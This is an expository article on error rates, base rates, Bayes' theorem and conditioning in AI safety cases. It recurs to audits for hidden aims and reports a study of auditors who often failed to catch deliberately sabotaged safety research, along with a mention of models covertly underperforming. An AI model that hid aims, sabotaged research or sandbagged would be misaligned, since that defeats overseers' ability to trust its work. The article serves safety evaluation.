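# Error rates of tests and the reliability of individual verdicts in safety cases

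## What error rates measure and what a safety case needs to know

Error rates describe how often a test goes wrong over many uses. A test that sorts systems into safe and unsafe has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of safe systems that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of unsafe systems that it passes. A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases often cite test results, and their readers want to know how far to trust the verdict on the one system they are considering. Error rates help answer that question but are not enough on their own, and statisticians, philosophers and engineers have given different accounts of what else is needed.

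### Where a test enters a safety case

Safety cases come from heavy industry. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after disasters of their own, including offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, connect this history with a change in regulation, in which regulators stopped prescribing designs and began to set goals, and whoever built or ran the system had to argue that it met them. They also report a standing complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries adopted them mostly because the idea is plausible on its face.

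Serious work on safety cases for advanced AI began in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers justify a deployment by arguing that the system is unlikely to cause significant harm in its particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its sample objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. In their account, a safety case concerns an individual system, unlike a company's general safety policy, which covers all its models. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

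Many safety cases divide their reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence as an artefact such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer wants to let a new model write and run code on the company's own servers. One claim in its safety case is that the model has no hidden aim that would lead it to sabotage this work. As evidence, the developer cites an audit in which a team of investigators looked for such an aim and found none, so the verdict is a pass. The developer also has to explain why a pass is a reason to believe the claim. An obvious explanation is that investigators with the tools used in the audit seldom miss a hidden aim when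 there is one, which is a statement about an error rate.

Developers can easily leave this step out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They also object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the grounds. If they are right about AI safety cases, those cases depend far more on test verdicts than aviation ones do, and have less other support to limit the damage from a mistaken pass.

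### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Measuring how often a test errs requires a set of cases whose true state is known by some other means. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on its true state and the test's result. Throughout, "positive" means "flagged as unsafe", following the usage in medicine, where a positive result is usually bad news.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
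| **Flag** (positive) | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Pass** (negative) | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, gives an example with realistic counts in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Of 220 people, 51 have a disease and 169 do not. The test is positive for 44 of the 51 people with the disease and 1 of the 169 without it. If "diseased" stands for "unsafe", we can calculate every quantity used in the rest of the discussion from these counts.

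| Quantity | Formula | FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 44/51 = 86.3% |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 7/51 = 13.7% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/169 = 0.6% |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cases | 51/220 = 23.2% |
| Predictive value of a flag | TP / (TP + FP) | 44/45 = 97.8% |
| Predictive value of a pass | TN / (TN + FN) | 168/175 = 96.0% |

Sensitivity and the false-negative rate add up to one, since the test either flags or passes every unsafe case. Medical writers usually report specificity, the share of safe cases that pass, instead of the false-positive rate, and these two also add up to one. The first three rows differ from the last two in their denominators. An error rate is the share of cases with one true state (a single column of the first table) that received a given verdict, while a predictive value is the share of cases with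 one verdict (a single row) that have a given true state. The seven people whom the test missed appear in both calculations, as 7 out of the 51 in their column and 7 out of the 175 in their row.

These figures are estimates. The sample included only 51 people with the disease, so the FDA's 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%. The method used to calculate such intervals produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of uses.

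Measuring error rates also requires knowing the true state of each case. The FDA allows the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" only where a reference standard, the best available method for establishing the true state, has sorted the cases. A manufacturer that compares its test with another imperfect test may report only how often the two agree, because both can be wrong about the same case. In the guidance's example of the same 220 people, the new test and an older, imperfect one agree about 211, but both are wrong about 7 of those. AI developers usually have no reference standard, since no laboratory method reveals whether a new model has a hidden aim. Researchers therefore measure how well audits work on models in which they have planted a fault themselves.

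### Type I and type II errors can change places

Statisticians also call the two mistakes type I and type II errors, and these names cause trouble in safety work. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default that stands until the data count strongly enough against it. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, and a "positive" trial is one that rejects it, so people learn to treat "type I error" and "false positive" as synonyms.

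"Type I error" and "false positive" stop being synonyms when the default is "the system is unsafe", as Buhl and colleagues recommend. Rejecting that default means approving the system, so a type I error is the approval of an unsafe system, which is a false negative in the vocabulary defined above. A type II error is withholding a safe system, which is a false positive.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the certification of language models this way. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerated threshold, and its procedure limits the probability of a type I error to a chosen level, such as 5%. A type I error here means certifying an unsafe model, so the 5% limit protects the public. A reader who took "type I" to mean "false alarm" would think it protects the developer from unfair rejection.

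Food regulators have dealt with both arrangements for years. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* explains, in a reflection on the European Food Safety Authority, that an applicant has to reject the hypothesis of no effect for a medicine, but the hypothesis that there is an effect for the safety of a food. European rules on genetically modified crops require both kinds of test. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (Kleter, van der Voet and colleagues, 2023) describes a difference test, which initially assumes that the new crop is the same as its conventional counterpart and limits the rate of false findings of "different" to, say, 5%. An equivalence test initially assumes that the crop differs from established varieties by at least a certain amount, and limits the rate of false findings of "equivalent".

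The choice of null hypothesis also determines who is at a disadvantage when data are scarce. A small field trial will seldom show a significant difference, so using a difference test alone benefits a careless applicant. Under an equivalence test, the same trial will seldom establish equivalence, so the applicant has to collect more data. The equivalence test is clearly the better fit for a safety case. If a report gives "a type I error rate of 5%" without stating the null hypothesis, readers can't tell which mistake is rare.

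### Verdicts on one output and verdicts on one model

AI developers use some tests to judge single items and others to judge whole models. An item is one answer, or one transcript of a model at work. A monitor that screens a deployed model's traffic may judge millions of items. Auditors who search research transcripts for sabotage also judge one item at a time, as in the experiment reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). The audit in the coding example judges a whole model, and the developer decides whether to deploy the model based on that single verdict.

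With item-level verdicts, error rates do what one would naively hope. The procedure of Feng and colleagues is a good illustration. A second language model acts as a judge and labels each response of the tested model as acceptable or not. The judge makes mistakes, so the researchers first compare it with human labels on a small sample and estimate its sensitivity and its false-positive rate (FPR). If the highest tolerable failure rate is α, then a model that sits exactly at this limit will have the following share of its responses flagged:

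α′ = FPR + (sensitivity − FPR) × α

If a judge catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and the limit is 25%, then α′ is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 27.5%. The model is certified only if the judge flags clearly less than 27.5% of its responses, by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's estimated rates. For a model at the limit, this judge would mislabel about 1,250 of every 10,000 responses. These mistakes hardly matter, because nobody relies on any single label and mistakes that occur at known rates can be corrected for over thousands of items.

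A certificate is a single verdict on a single model, with no other verdicts to average it with. The 5% limit on type I errors means that if a model is unacceptable, at most about 5% of the samples a tester could draw from it would lead to a certificate. This limit concerns hypothetical samples, and it does not imply that 95 of every 100 certified models are acceptable.

A further difficulty with model-level rates is that they can count different things. *AuditBench* (2026), a later comparison of auditing methods, recounts a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Three out of four is the success rate of different teams on the same model. A developer who relies on one team's pass for one new model would rather know how many different faulty models that team would catch, which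 the game was not built to measure.

### Two probabilities that look alike

The false-negative rate is the probability that an unsafe system passes the test. The reader of a safety case needs to know the probability that a system that passed is unsafe. These two probabilities can be very different.

Altman and Bland (1994) point out in *Diagnostic tests 2*, a short note for doctors, that the purpose of a diagnostic test is to make a diagnosis, but sensitivity and specificity do not give the probability that the diagnosis is right. In their example, a liver scan came back normal for 27 of 258 patients with abnormal livers, a false-negative rate of about 10%. But only 81 patients in all had a normal scan, so a third of the normal results were wrong. A patient who took 10% as the chance that a normal result was wrong would have been badly misled. If a quarter of the patients had abnormal livers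 instead of three quarters, a scan with the same error rates would be wrong in only about 5% of its normal results.

People with professional training often confuse the two probabilities. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) described a COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 90% to 681 French-speaking medical students and doctors, and asked how probable it was that a patient with a positive result had the disease. The right answer was 26%, because few people in the scenario were infected. Only 15% of the respondents came within five percentage points of it, while 38% gave the sensitivity as their answer. Their median confidence was 80 out of 100. Respondents with more advanced statistical training did no better than the rest. Stating the problem in counts of patients instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from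 9% to 21%. The respondents face such questions at work, and there is no obvious reason to expect readers of an AI safety case to do better.

Suppose the audit of the coding model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Of every 100 models with a hidden aim, it flags 90 and passes 10; of every 100 models without one, it flags 20 and passes 80. The developer submits its new model, and it passes. The probability that this model has a hidden aim is the share of passing models that have one, which is not the same as the 10% of models with hidden aims that pass. Calculating it requires the base rate of hidden aims among models like this one, which can't be read off the audit's error rates, and Bayes' theorem to combine the base rate with those error rates.

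## From error rates to the probability that a verdict is correct

In statistics, the prior is the probability that a case is unsafe before the verdict is taken into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem converts the prior into the posterior. For the developer in the coding example, the obvious prior is the base rate: if 10% of similar models have a hidden aim, the prior probability that the new model has one is 10%. Some philosophers dispute this choice of prior, though not the arithmetic that follows, and their reasons matter most when the system is new.

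### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Textbooks usually write the theorem like this, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass)

The awkward term is P(pass), the share of all models that pass, because it already mixes the base rate with both error rates. It drops out if one writes the same equation for P(safe | pass) and divides the first equation by the second:

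P(unsafe | pass) / P(safe | pass) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × [P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a system is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. A verdict changes the odds only through its likelihood ratio. The audit in the coding example passes 10% of models with a hidden aim and 80% of models without one, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.10/0.80, or 1/8. It flags 90% of models with a hidden aim and 20% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5.

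Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden aim, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A pass changes the odds to 1 to 792, so the posterior probability that a model that passes has a hidden aim is 1/793, or 0.13%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim, and 10 of those pass. Of the other 9,900 models, 7,920 pass. Therefore, 10 of the 7,930 models that pass have a hidden aim, or 0.13%.

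| Base rate | Prior odds | Probability unsafe after a pass | Probability unsafe after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.13% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 11% | 82% |

In this table, the base rate affects the probability that a model is unsafe more than the verdict does. A model flagged at a base rate of 1% is less likely to be unsafe than an unaudited model at a base rate of 10%. A model that passes at a base rate of 50% is slightly more likely to be unsafe than that unaudited model.

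A predictive value can also be high when the test adds little to it. If the base rate of unsafe models is 1%, a model that passes the audit has a 99.87% probability of being safe, up from 99% before the audit. Passing every model without examining it would give the right verdict 99% of the time, whereas the audit is right for only about 80% of models because it raises many false alarms. A safety case that quotes the 99.87% without the base rate can make the audit seem to have raised the probability of safety much more than it did.

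A developer can also use the odds form to decide which error rate to work on. Halving the audit's false-negative rate to 5% changes the likelihood ratio of a pass from 1/8 to 1/16, which makes a pass twice as strong as evidence of safety. Halving the false-positive rate to 10% doubles the weight of a flag but only changes the ratio for a pass from 1/8 to 1/9. Safety cases mostly cite passes, so they depend above all on the false-negative rate. That rate is also harder to measure, because someone first has to find or build unsafe systems to run the audit on.

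### Auditors looking for sabotage

The error rates in the coding example are invented, and they make the audit look too accurate. Shenoy and colleagues measured some real error rates in November 2026. Leading AI developers plan to automate much of their research, including safety research, and a system with its own aims could corrupt that work while appearing to cooperate. The experiment tested whether auditors would notice, with a human expert playing the role of the AI system.

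One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then redid nine of them, three of them twice, aiming for a wrong headline conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits, each of a single record. For each audit they had 90 minutes of working time, the full log of the project, help from AI models, and as much computing power as they wanted for their own experiments. They knew that about half the records were sabotaged, and they gave each record a probability of being sabotaged, from 0 to 100%.

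With the cut-off at 50%, the auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of the 49 audits of honest work. Their sensitivity was therefore 55% and their false-positive rate 35%, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Sabotage was common in the experiment, and 30 of the 47 flags were right. Shenoy and colleagues asked what would happen if only 1% of research were sabotaged and the two rates stayed the same. In that case, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false alarms, so only 1.6% of the flags would be right.

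The same counts give the figure for passes, which matters more for a safety case. The auditors passed 25 of the 55 sabotaged cases and 32 of the 49 honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. At a base rate of 1%, a pass therefore lowers the probability of sabotage only to about 0.7%. A company would have almost no more reason to trust a piece of research after an expert had examined it for an hour and a half, with every tool available, and passed it.

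Moving the cut-off does not make a flag much more informative. At 30%, the auditors flagged 45 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work but also 36 of the 49 audits of honest work. At 70%, they flagged 12 and 10. A flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 at both cut-offs. Two audits of sabotaged work and none of honest work reached 90%, but Shenoy and colleagues do not treat a flag at that level as infallible, because zero false alarms in 49 audits does not establish a false-alarm rate of zero. Even a ratio of 1.1 may be too high. An audit of sabotaged work got a higher probability than an audit of honest work 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. The best AI auditors scored 73% to 74% on the same measure, which Shenoy and colleagues still consider too weak for settings where sabotage is rare.

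Applying these error rates to a setting where 1% of records are sabotaged is only an illustration. The organisers told the auditors to start from a 50% chance of sabotage. Auditors who expected sabotage in one record out of a hundred would presumably flag far fewer records, which would change both error rates. When people make the judgments, one can't always vary the base rate and treat the error rates as fixed.

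### The charge of the base-rate fallacy

Many of the medical students and doctors in the COVID-19 example mistook the test's sensitivity for the probability that a positive result was correct. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the base-rate fallacy, and they have argued for almost thirty years about whether one school of statistics commits it as a matter of principle.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo judges inferences by how often the method behind them would go wrong. In her account, data are good grounds for a claim if they fit it and if the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. She calls this severity. Colin Howson, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, called the rule unsound in *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997) and offered a simple counterexample. Suppose a medical test never misses a disease but wrongly flags 5% of healthy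 people, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. A positive result seems to meet Mayo's conditions, since a healthy person would very probably have tested negative. Yet a person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill.

In *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, Mayo (1997) replied that she would not use a hypothesis test here. If a patient is picked at random from a population with a known disease rate, then "this patient is ill" is an event with a known frequency, and a frequentist can apply Bayes' theorem to it. Hypothesis tests are for the many scientific claims that have no such frequency. In *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, Dethier (2025) checked this against the founders of the theory and current textbooks, and concluded that Mayo is right and that Howson misdescribed what he was attacking.

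Spanos (2010) went further in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, arguing that medical tests only superficially resemble statistical tests. He argued that a medical test has built-in error rates and is applied to a single patient, whereas the error probabilities of a statistical test depend on the sample size. This may well protect statistical tests from the base-rate objection, but it doesn't help a developer who relies on an audit, because an audit that gives one verdict on one model, at error rates measured beforehand, is much more like the medical test. Howson and Mayo would do the same calculation if the base rate of hidden aims were known and the model had been drawn at random, but they disagree when those conditions fail.

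Mayo's second reply addresses that situation with the example of Isaac, a high-school student who passes tests of college readiness. Nearly all ready students pass, and so do 5% of unready ones. Isaac comes from Fewready, a town where one student in 1,000 is ready, so a critic calculates that the probability he is ready is only about 2%. If he came from a town where half the students were ready, the probability would be 95% with the same scores. The calculation starts by using the frequency in Fewready as Isaac's own chance of being ready, a step that Mayo (2018) calls a fallacy of "probabilistic instantiation" in *How Not to Corrupt Power*. A student drawn at random from the town has a 0.1% chance of being ready, but it does not follow that Isaac in particular does.

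Peter Achinstein, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, granted the point only for people who define probability as frequency. Mayo's *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) quotes his answer that he means "epistemic probability", which measures how much reason there is to believe something. If Isaac is a random draw from the town, then on Achinstein's view one should believe to degree 0.1% that he is ready, before seeing his scores. Achinstein did not consider this a matter of opinion, and in *Induction and Severe Testing* (2010) he and Mayo agree that whether something is evidence for a claim is an objective and empirical fact. He objected that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be very improbable, and he could not see how passing then gives anyone a good reason to believe it. In one of his examples, which Spanos reproduces, a positive result is 40,000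 times as probable in people with the disease as in people without it. The disease affects one person in ten million, so the probability that someone who tests positive has it is still only 0.4%.

Mayo answered that, on these terms, no score Isaac could get would count as evidence that he is ready. He is almost certainly unready if he scores high, and even more certainly unready if he scores low. Mayo also argued that one could declare every student in Fewready unready and almost never be wrong, without having learned anything about any of them. This second argument is good, and it applies equally to the procedure that passes every model without examining it. The first is weaker, because a Bayesian can ask for more testing. High scores on three independent sets of tests with the same error rates would raise the probability that Isaac is ready to 89%. The example is also persuasive partly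 because it is unfair to judge a student by his neighbours, and a decision about deploying a model has no obvious counterpart to that unfairness.

Dethier doubts that either side can win with such examples. Achinstein's argument assumes that posterior probability is what people care about when they assess a hypothesis, and many epistemologists would disagree. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 can be 99.99% sure of losing, but on a common view she does not *know* it, since she would believe the same thing if her ticket were the winner. Knowledge requires a belief that responds to the truth, and error rates measure how well a method responds to it. Mayo's example, in which a dubious prior swamps good test data, is no more decisive. People who see statistics as a set of tools may take it as a reason not to use Bayes' theorem in that case, but those who see statistics as a kind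 of logic will keep using the theorem and reply that bad premises lead to bad conclusions in any logic.

People judging a safety case can't wait for philosophers to settle this, and perhaps they don't need to. Whoever decides whether to deploy a system has to weigh the harm it would do if it were unsafe by the probability that it is unsafe, so some kind of posterior probability is hard to avoid. The sample objective of Buhl and colleagues, a yearly probability of disaster below one in ten million, is a statement of this kind. But Mayo's objection still applies to any prior that a developer has merely borrowed from a population. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo distinguishes claims that are highly probable from claims that have been well probed. If a developer skipped its audit and cited a low base rate, its claim that the system is safe would be probable, but nobody would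 have probed it.

### Why the base rate of unsafe models is hard to state

Without a reference standard for hidden aims, a developer cannot count how many earlier models had them, but it could try to estimate the base rate from its audits. The formula that Feng and colleagues use for single responses also holds for whole models. Rearranged, it gives the base rate as the share of models flagged minus the false-positive rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. If an audit has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and the developer has flagged 5 of 20 earlier models, the estimated base rate is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 7%. With 4 flags the estimate would have been zero, and with 6 it would have been 14%. A few dozen models are too few for this method, and no developer has thousands.

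It is also unclear which models to count. Mayo raises the same problem against John Ioannidis's 2005 argument that most claimed research findings are false, which treats hypotheses like patients and asks what share of the "positive" ones are true. In a later version by Colquhoun, 10% of tested effects are real, studies detect 80% of those, and 5% of the non-existent effects also give a positive result, so 36% of the positive findings are false. Mayo objects that nobody has a list of all the hypotheses in a field, let alone knows how many are true, and that one could get almost any figure by choosing which fields to combine. The developer of a new model could likewise count all language models, only its own, or only those with similar training, and it will be tempted to pick the group with the cleanest record.

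The reason for testing changes the base rate too. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* compares a person picked at random for a test with one who walks into a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The base rate for the second person should come from people with those symptoms, among whom the disease is far more common. Spanos similarly distinguishes a patient chosen at random from one who asks for the test. Auditing every model before release is like screening. If a company audits a model because a monitor detected strange behavior, a base rate from routine audits would be much too low.

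Base rates for research sabotage have a complication that those for most diseases lack, because a single model may produce thousands of research records at one company. The base rate among those records is zero if the model has no inclination to sabotage, and could be high if it does. An estimate such as 1% may therefore be an average of these two cases and accurate for neither. Shenoy and colleagues say their experiment does not estimate how often deployed systems would attempt sabotage. They note that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, although some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. Such evidence also soon goes out of date, because the next model may be trained differently and be more able to act on any aims it has.

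Difficulties like these were part of why the founders of hypothesis testing left priors out. Dethier quotes Egon Pearson, who developed the theory with Jerzy Neyman, recalling that they could rarely express prior information in numbers they were confident in, so they had to proceed another way.

### Ranges and bounds in place of a single base rate

Without a precise base rate, a developer can still apply Bayes' theorem to a range of priors and report how the verdict changes each one. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, allows for indeterminate probability judgments of this kind and distinguishes being permitted to use a base rate as one's probability from being required to.

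The likelihood ratio is the simplest figure to report, and readers can combine it with their own priors. It also limits how much a pass can lower the probability that a model is unsafe, whatever the base rate. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 1/8 lowers that probability by at most a factor of eight, and by less when the base rate is high (from 50% to 11%, for instance). The pass in the sabotage experiment lowers it by at most about 30%. A reader who needs a hundredfold reduction can tell, without estimating how common unsafe models are, that neither pass is enough.

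If the developer can defend a range for the base rate, the posterior has a range too. A higher base rate always gives a higher posterior, so it is enough to calculate the posterior at each end of the range. In the audit of the coding model, a base rate between 1% and 10% gives a posterior between 0.13% and 1.4% after a pass. If the base rate could be as high as 50%, the highest posterior is 11%. A cautious reader would use the highest posterior, which assumes the worst base rate in the range.

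One can also run the calculation backwards from the risk that the decision-maker will tolerate. Dividing that risk, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the highest acceptable prior odds.

| Tolerable probability of a hidden aim after a pass | Highest acceptable prior |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

This is probably the most useful form for a safety case. A developer that claims a risk below 0.1% based on this audit has to believe that fewer than one in 100 such models had a hidden aim before the audit. A reviewer can then ask what supports that belief, which would be hidden if the developer reported only the final figure.

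A rough idea of the base rate can be enough to show that a flag is probably wrong. Matthews (2025), writing in the statistics magazine *Significance*, points out that if both of a test's error rates are higher than the base rate, a positive result is more likely wrong than right. A flag is probably wrong when the base rate times the sensitivity is smaller than the share of safe cases times the false-positive rate. If the false-negative rate exceeds the base rate, the sensitivity is smaller than the share of safe cases. If the false-positive rate also exceeds the base rate, the first product must be smaller than the second. For the coding audit, with error rates of 10% and 20%, a flag is therefore probably wrong at any base rate below 10%. (The exact threshold is 18%.) In the sabotage experiment the error rates were 45% and 35%, so most flags would be false alarms at any base rate below 35%,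 and the conclusion does not depend on the base rate being 1%.

All of these methods need some upper limit on the prior. If the prior could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so could the probability after the audit, whatever the verdict and however low the error rates. The developer has to justify the limit separately in the safety case, using evidence from outside the audit, such as evidence about how it trained the model.

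## Why an average error rate can misdescribe the case at hand

The calculations so far used the same false-negative rate, 10%, for every model that passed the coding audit. That rate is an average over a collection of faulty models, some easier to catch than others. An assessor can often see that the case at hand resembles only part of such a collection. If misses were much rarer or more common in that part than in the whole collection, even an accurately measured average is the wrong number for this case.

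### Two instruments and a coin toss

The standard example comes from the statistician David Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), which describes two bell curves with the same unknown mean, one far more spread out than the other. A randomising device picks one with equal chances, and the experimenter, who knows which was picked, takes a single observation from it. Later writers usually replace the curves with measuring instruments. Mayo's version, in *Cox’s (1958) weighing machine example* (2017), has one scale that is always right and another that is right half the time. Someone who uses each equally often gets the right weight three times out of four, but if she knows she has just used the bad scale, she should trust the reading only half as much as one from the good scale.

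Suppose the coding audit has a deep form, which misses 1% of models with a hidden aim, and a shallow form, which misses 19%. A coin toss decides which form each model gets. Both forms wrongly flag 20% of models without a hidden aim. Of all models, 10% have a hidden aim.

| What the assessor knows | False-negative rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of a hidden aim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
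| The audit was deep | 1% | 1/80 | 0.14% |
| The audit was shallow | 19% | 1/4.2 | 2.6% |
| Only that there was an audit | 10% | 1/8 | 1.4% |

The 10% is a correct average. Of 1,000 models with a hidden aim, 500 get each audit; 5 pass the deep one and 95 pass the shallow one. The average is also the right figure for someone who knows only that the model passed one of the two audits. Nobody who knows which audit took place should quote it, and it isn't a safe compromise, because it can lead to errors in both directions. If the company tolerates a 1% risk, using the average would lead it to hold back models that passed the deep audit, whose risk is a seventh of the limit. If it tolerates 2%, using the average would lead it to release models that passed only the shallow audit, whose risk is above the limit.

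Cox also showed that a tester who cares only about averages has a reason to accept more false rejections with one of the instruments. Suppose the tester may reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. One rule is to reject when the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above the null value, using the standard deviation of the instrument that took the reading. The tester can detect more real effects on average by rejecting beyond 1.28 standard deviations on the imprecise instrument and only beyond 5 on the precise one. The precise instrument still detects nearly every real effect at this stricter limit, so the tester can use almost the whole error allowance on the imprecise one. The imprecise instrument's error rate then rises to nearly 10%, while the average stays at 5%. Cox accepted this second rule for someone who wants certain long-run properties, though he doubted that these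 were sensible properties to want. He called it "surely no good" for learning from the data one actually has. A company that promised only an average false-negative rate could similarly concentrate its auditing effort where it improves the average most, and a model that got a shallow audit would be no safer for the careful audits of other models.

The remedy, which statisticians call conditioning, is to calculate the error rate only over occasions that share some known feature with the present one. Cox required that this feature not itself be evidence about the question, and the coin toss meets that requirement. But if the company orders deep audits for models that already worry it, the depth of an audit is evidence about the model, and the assessor has to change the prior as well as the false-negative rate. With a prior of 30% for these models, a pass in the deep audit leaves a probability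 of 0.5%, not 0.14%.

Frequentists also accept conditioning of this kind. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, gives the more ordinary case of a laboratory that runs an assay with a sample of 10 on some days and 20 on others, depending on whether an employee is off sick. He writes that virtually every statistician would report the error probability for the sample size actually used. Mayo, whose whole approach rests on error probabilities, argues in *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025) that conditioning is fully justified within frequentist statistics when the purpose is scientific inference.

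### Subsets that an assessor can recognise

Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, had a general rule for when an average applies to a single case. In *The Nature of Probability*, Fisher (1958) sets three requirements for a correct statement of probability: there is a reference set in which one can measure a proportion, the case belongs to that set, and nobody can recognise a relevant subset that contains the case.

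His example is an expected birth. A registrar whose records show 51% boys may properly give 51% as the probability of a boy. But if the records also show a different proportion among first births, and this is a first birth, the registrar has to use the figure for first births.

Fisher uses the example of a gambler who has bet on throwing an ace to show why a "recognisable relevant subset" must be both recognisable and relevant. The gambler can recognise throws made on a Friday, but they are not relevant, because aces are no more common on Fridays. Throws that land on an odd number are relevant, because aces are more common among them, but dice makers take care that nobody can recognise these throws in advance. Fisher then supposes that the gambler sits beside a student who can foresee throws, and who nudges him when an ace is coming and is right a third of the time. The throws with a nudge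 are both recognisable and relevant, so for this gambler the probability of an ace after a nudge is a third. If the student turns out to have no such gift, the probability goes back to a sixth.

The day of the week presumably has no bearing on how reliable the coding audit is, but the audit's depth does. The audit misses every model whose hidden aim appears only in situations the auditors never try, and no one can tell whether a given model is one of these.

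Fisher connected this with a difference between deduction and statements of uncertainty. A mathematician who can prove a theorem from three axioms may ignore the other two, since they can't undo the proof. A statement of probability also implies that nothing else relevant is known, so another known fact can make it wrong. By this standard, a developer is mistaken to quote 10% for a model it knows had a shallow audit, even though the number comes from a properly conducted study. An outside reviewer who uses the same 10% because nobody mentioned the depth of the audit has made no mistake, but ought to ask about it.

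According to Zabell (1992), Fisher at first based his calculations on all possible samples, much as his rival Jerzy Neyman did. He abandoned these for conditional calculations after trying to extend his methods to problems with several unknown quantities.

### Judging a test before and after the result

A developer knows the depth of an audit before it starts, and can sometimes also tell from the result that the average error rate does not apply. In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished between judging a test before a trial and judging it afterwards. Before the trial, choosing a test is like choosing a bet, and one needs error rates to compare the bets. After the trial, one asks how well the particular result supports each hypothesis. Hacking considered the tests of Neyman and Pearson suitable for choosing the bet but not for evaluating the result.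 For that he used likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed result under each hypothesis.

An example from the lecture notes *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (Rohde, 2004) applies almost unchanged to the certification of AI models. Suppose that an unsafe model handles a quarter of all test situations correctly, a safe one handles three quarters, and a tester tries 30 situations. The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, with a 5% limit on wrongly rejecting it. Standard theory then gives a rule that passes every model with 12 or more correct responses. This rule has low error rates, passing 5% of unsafe models and failing only about one safe model in 100,000.

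Suppose a model gets exactly 12 right, and so passes. An unsafe model is 729 times as likely as a safe one to get exactly 12. If 10% of models are unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is almost 99%, even though the test passes only one unsafe model in 20. This is because the few unsafe models that pass score 12 or a little more, while safe models typically score about 22.

With a better cut-off of 16 correct responses, both error rates fall below 0.3%, and no passing score favours the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. But passing scores still differ in how strongly they support the hypothesis that it is safe. The likelihood ratio is about 1/1,200 for a pass in general and 1/9 for a score of exactly 16.

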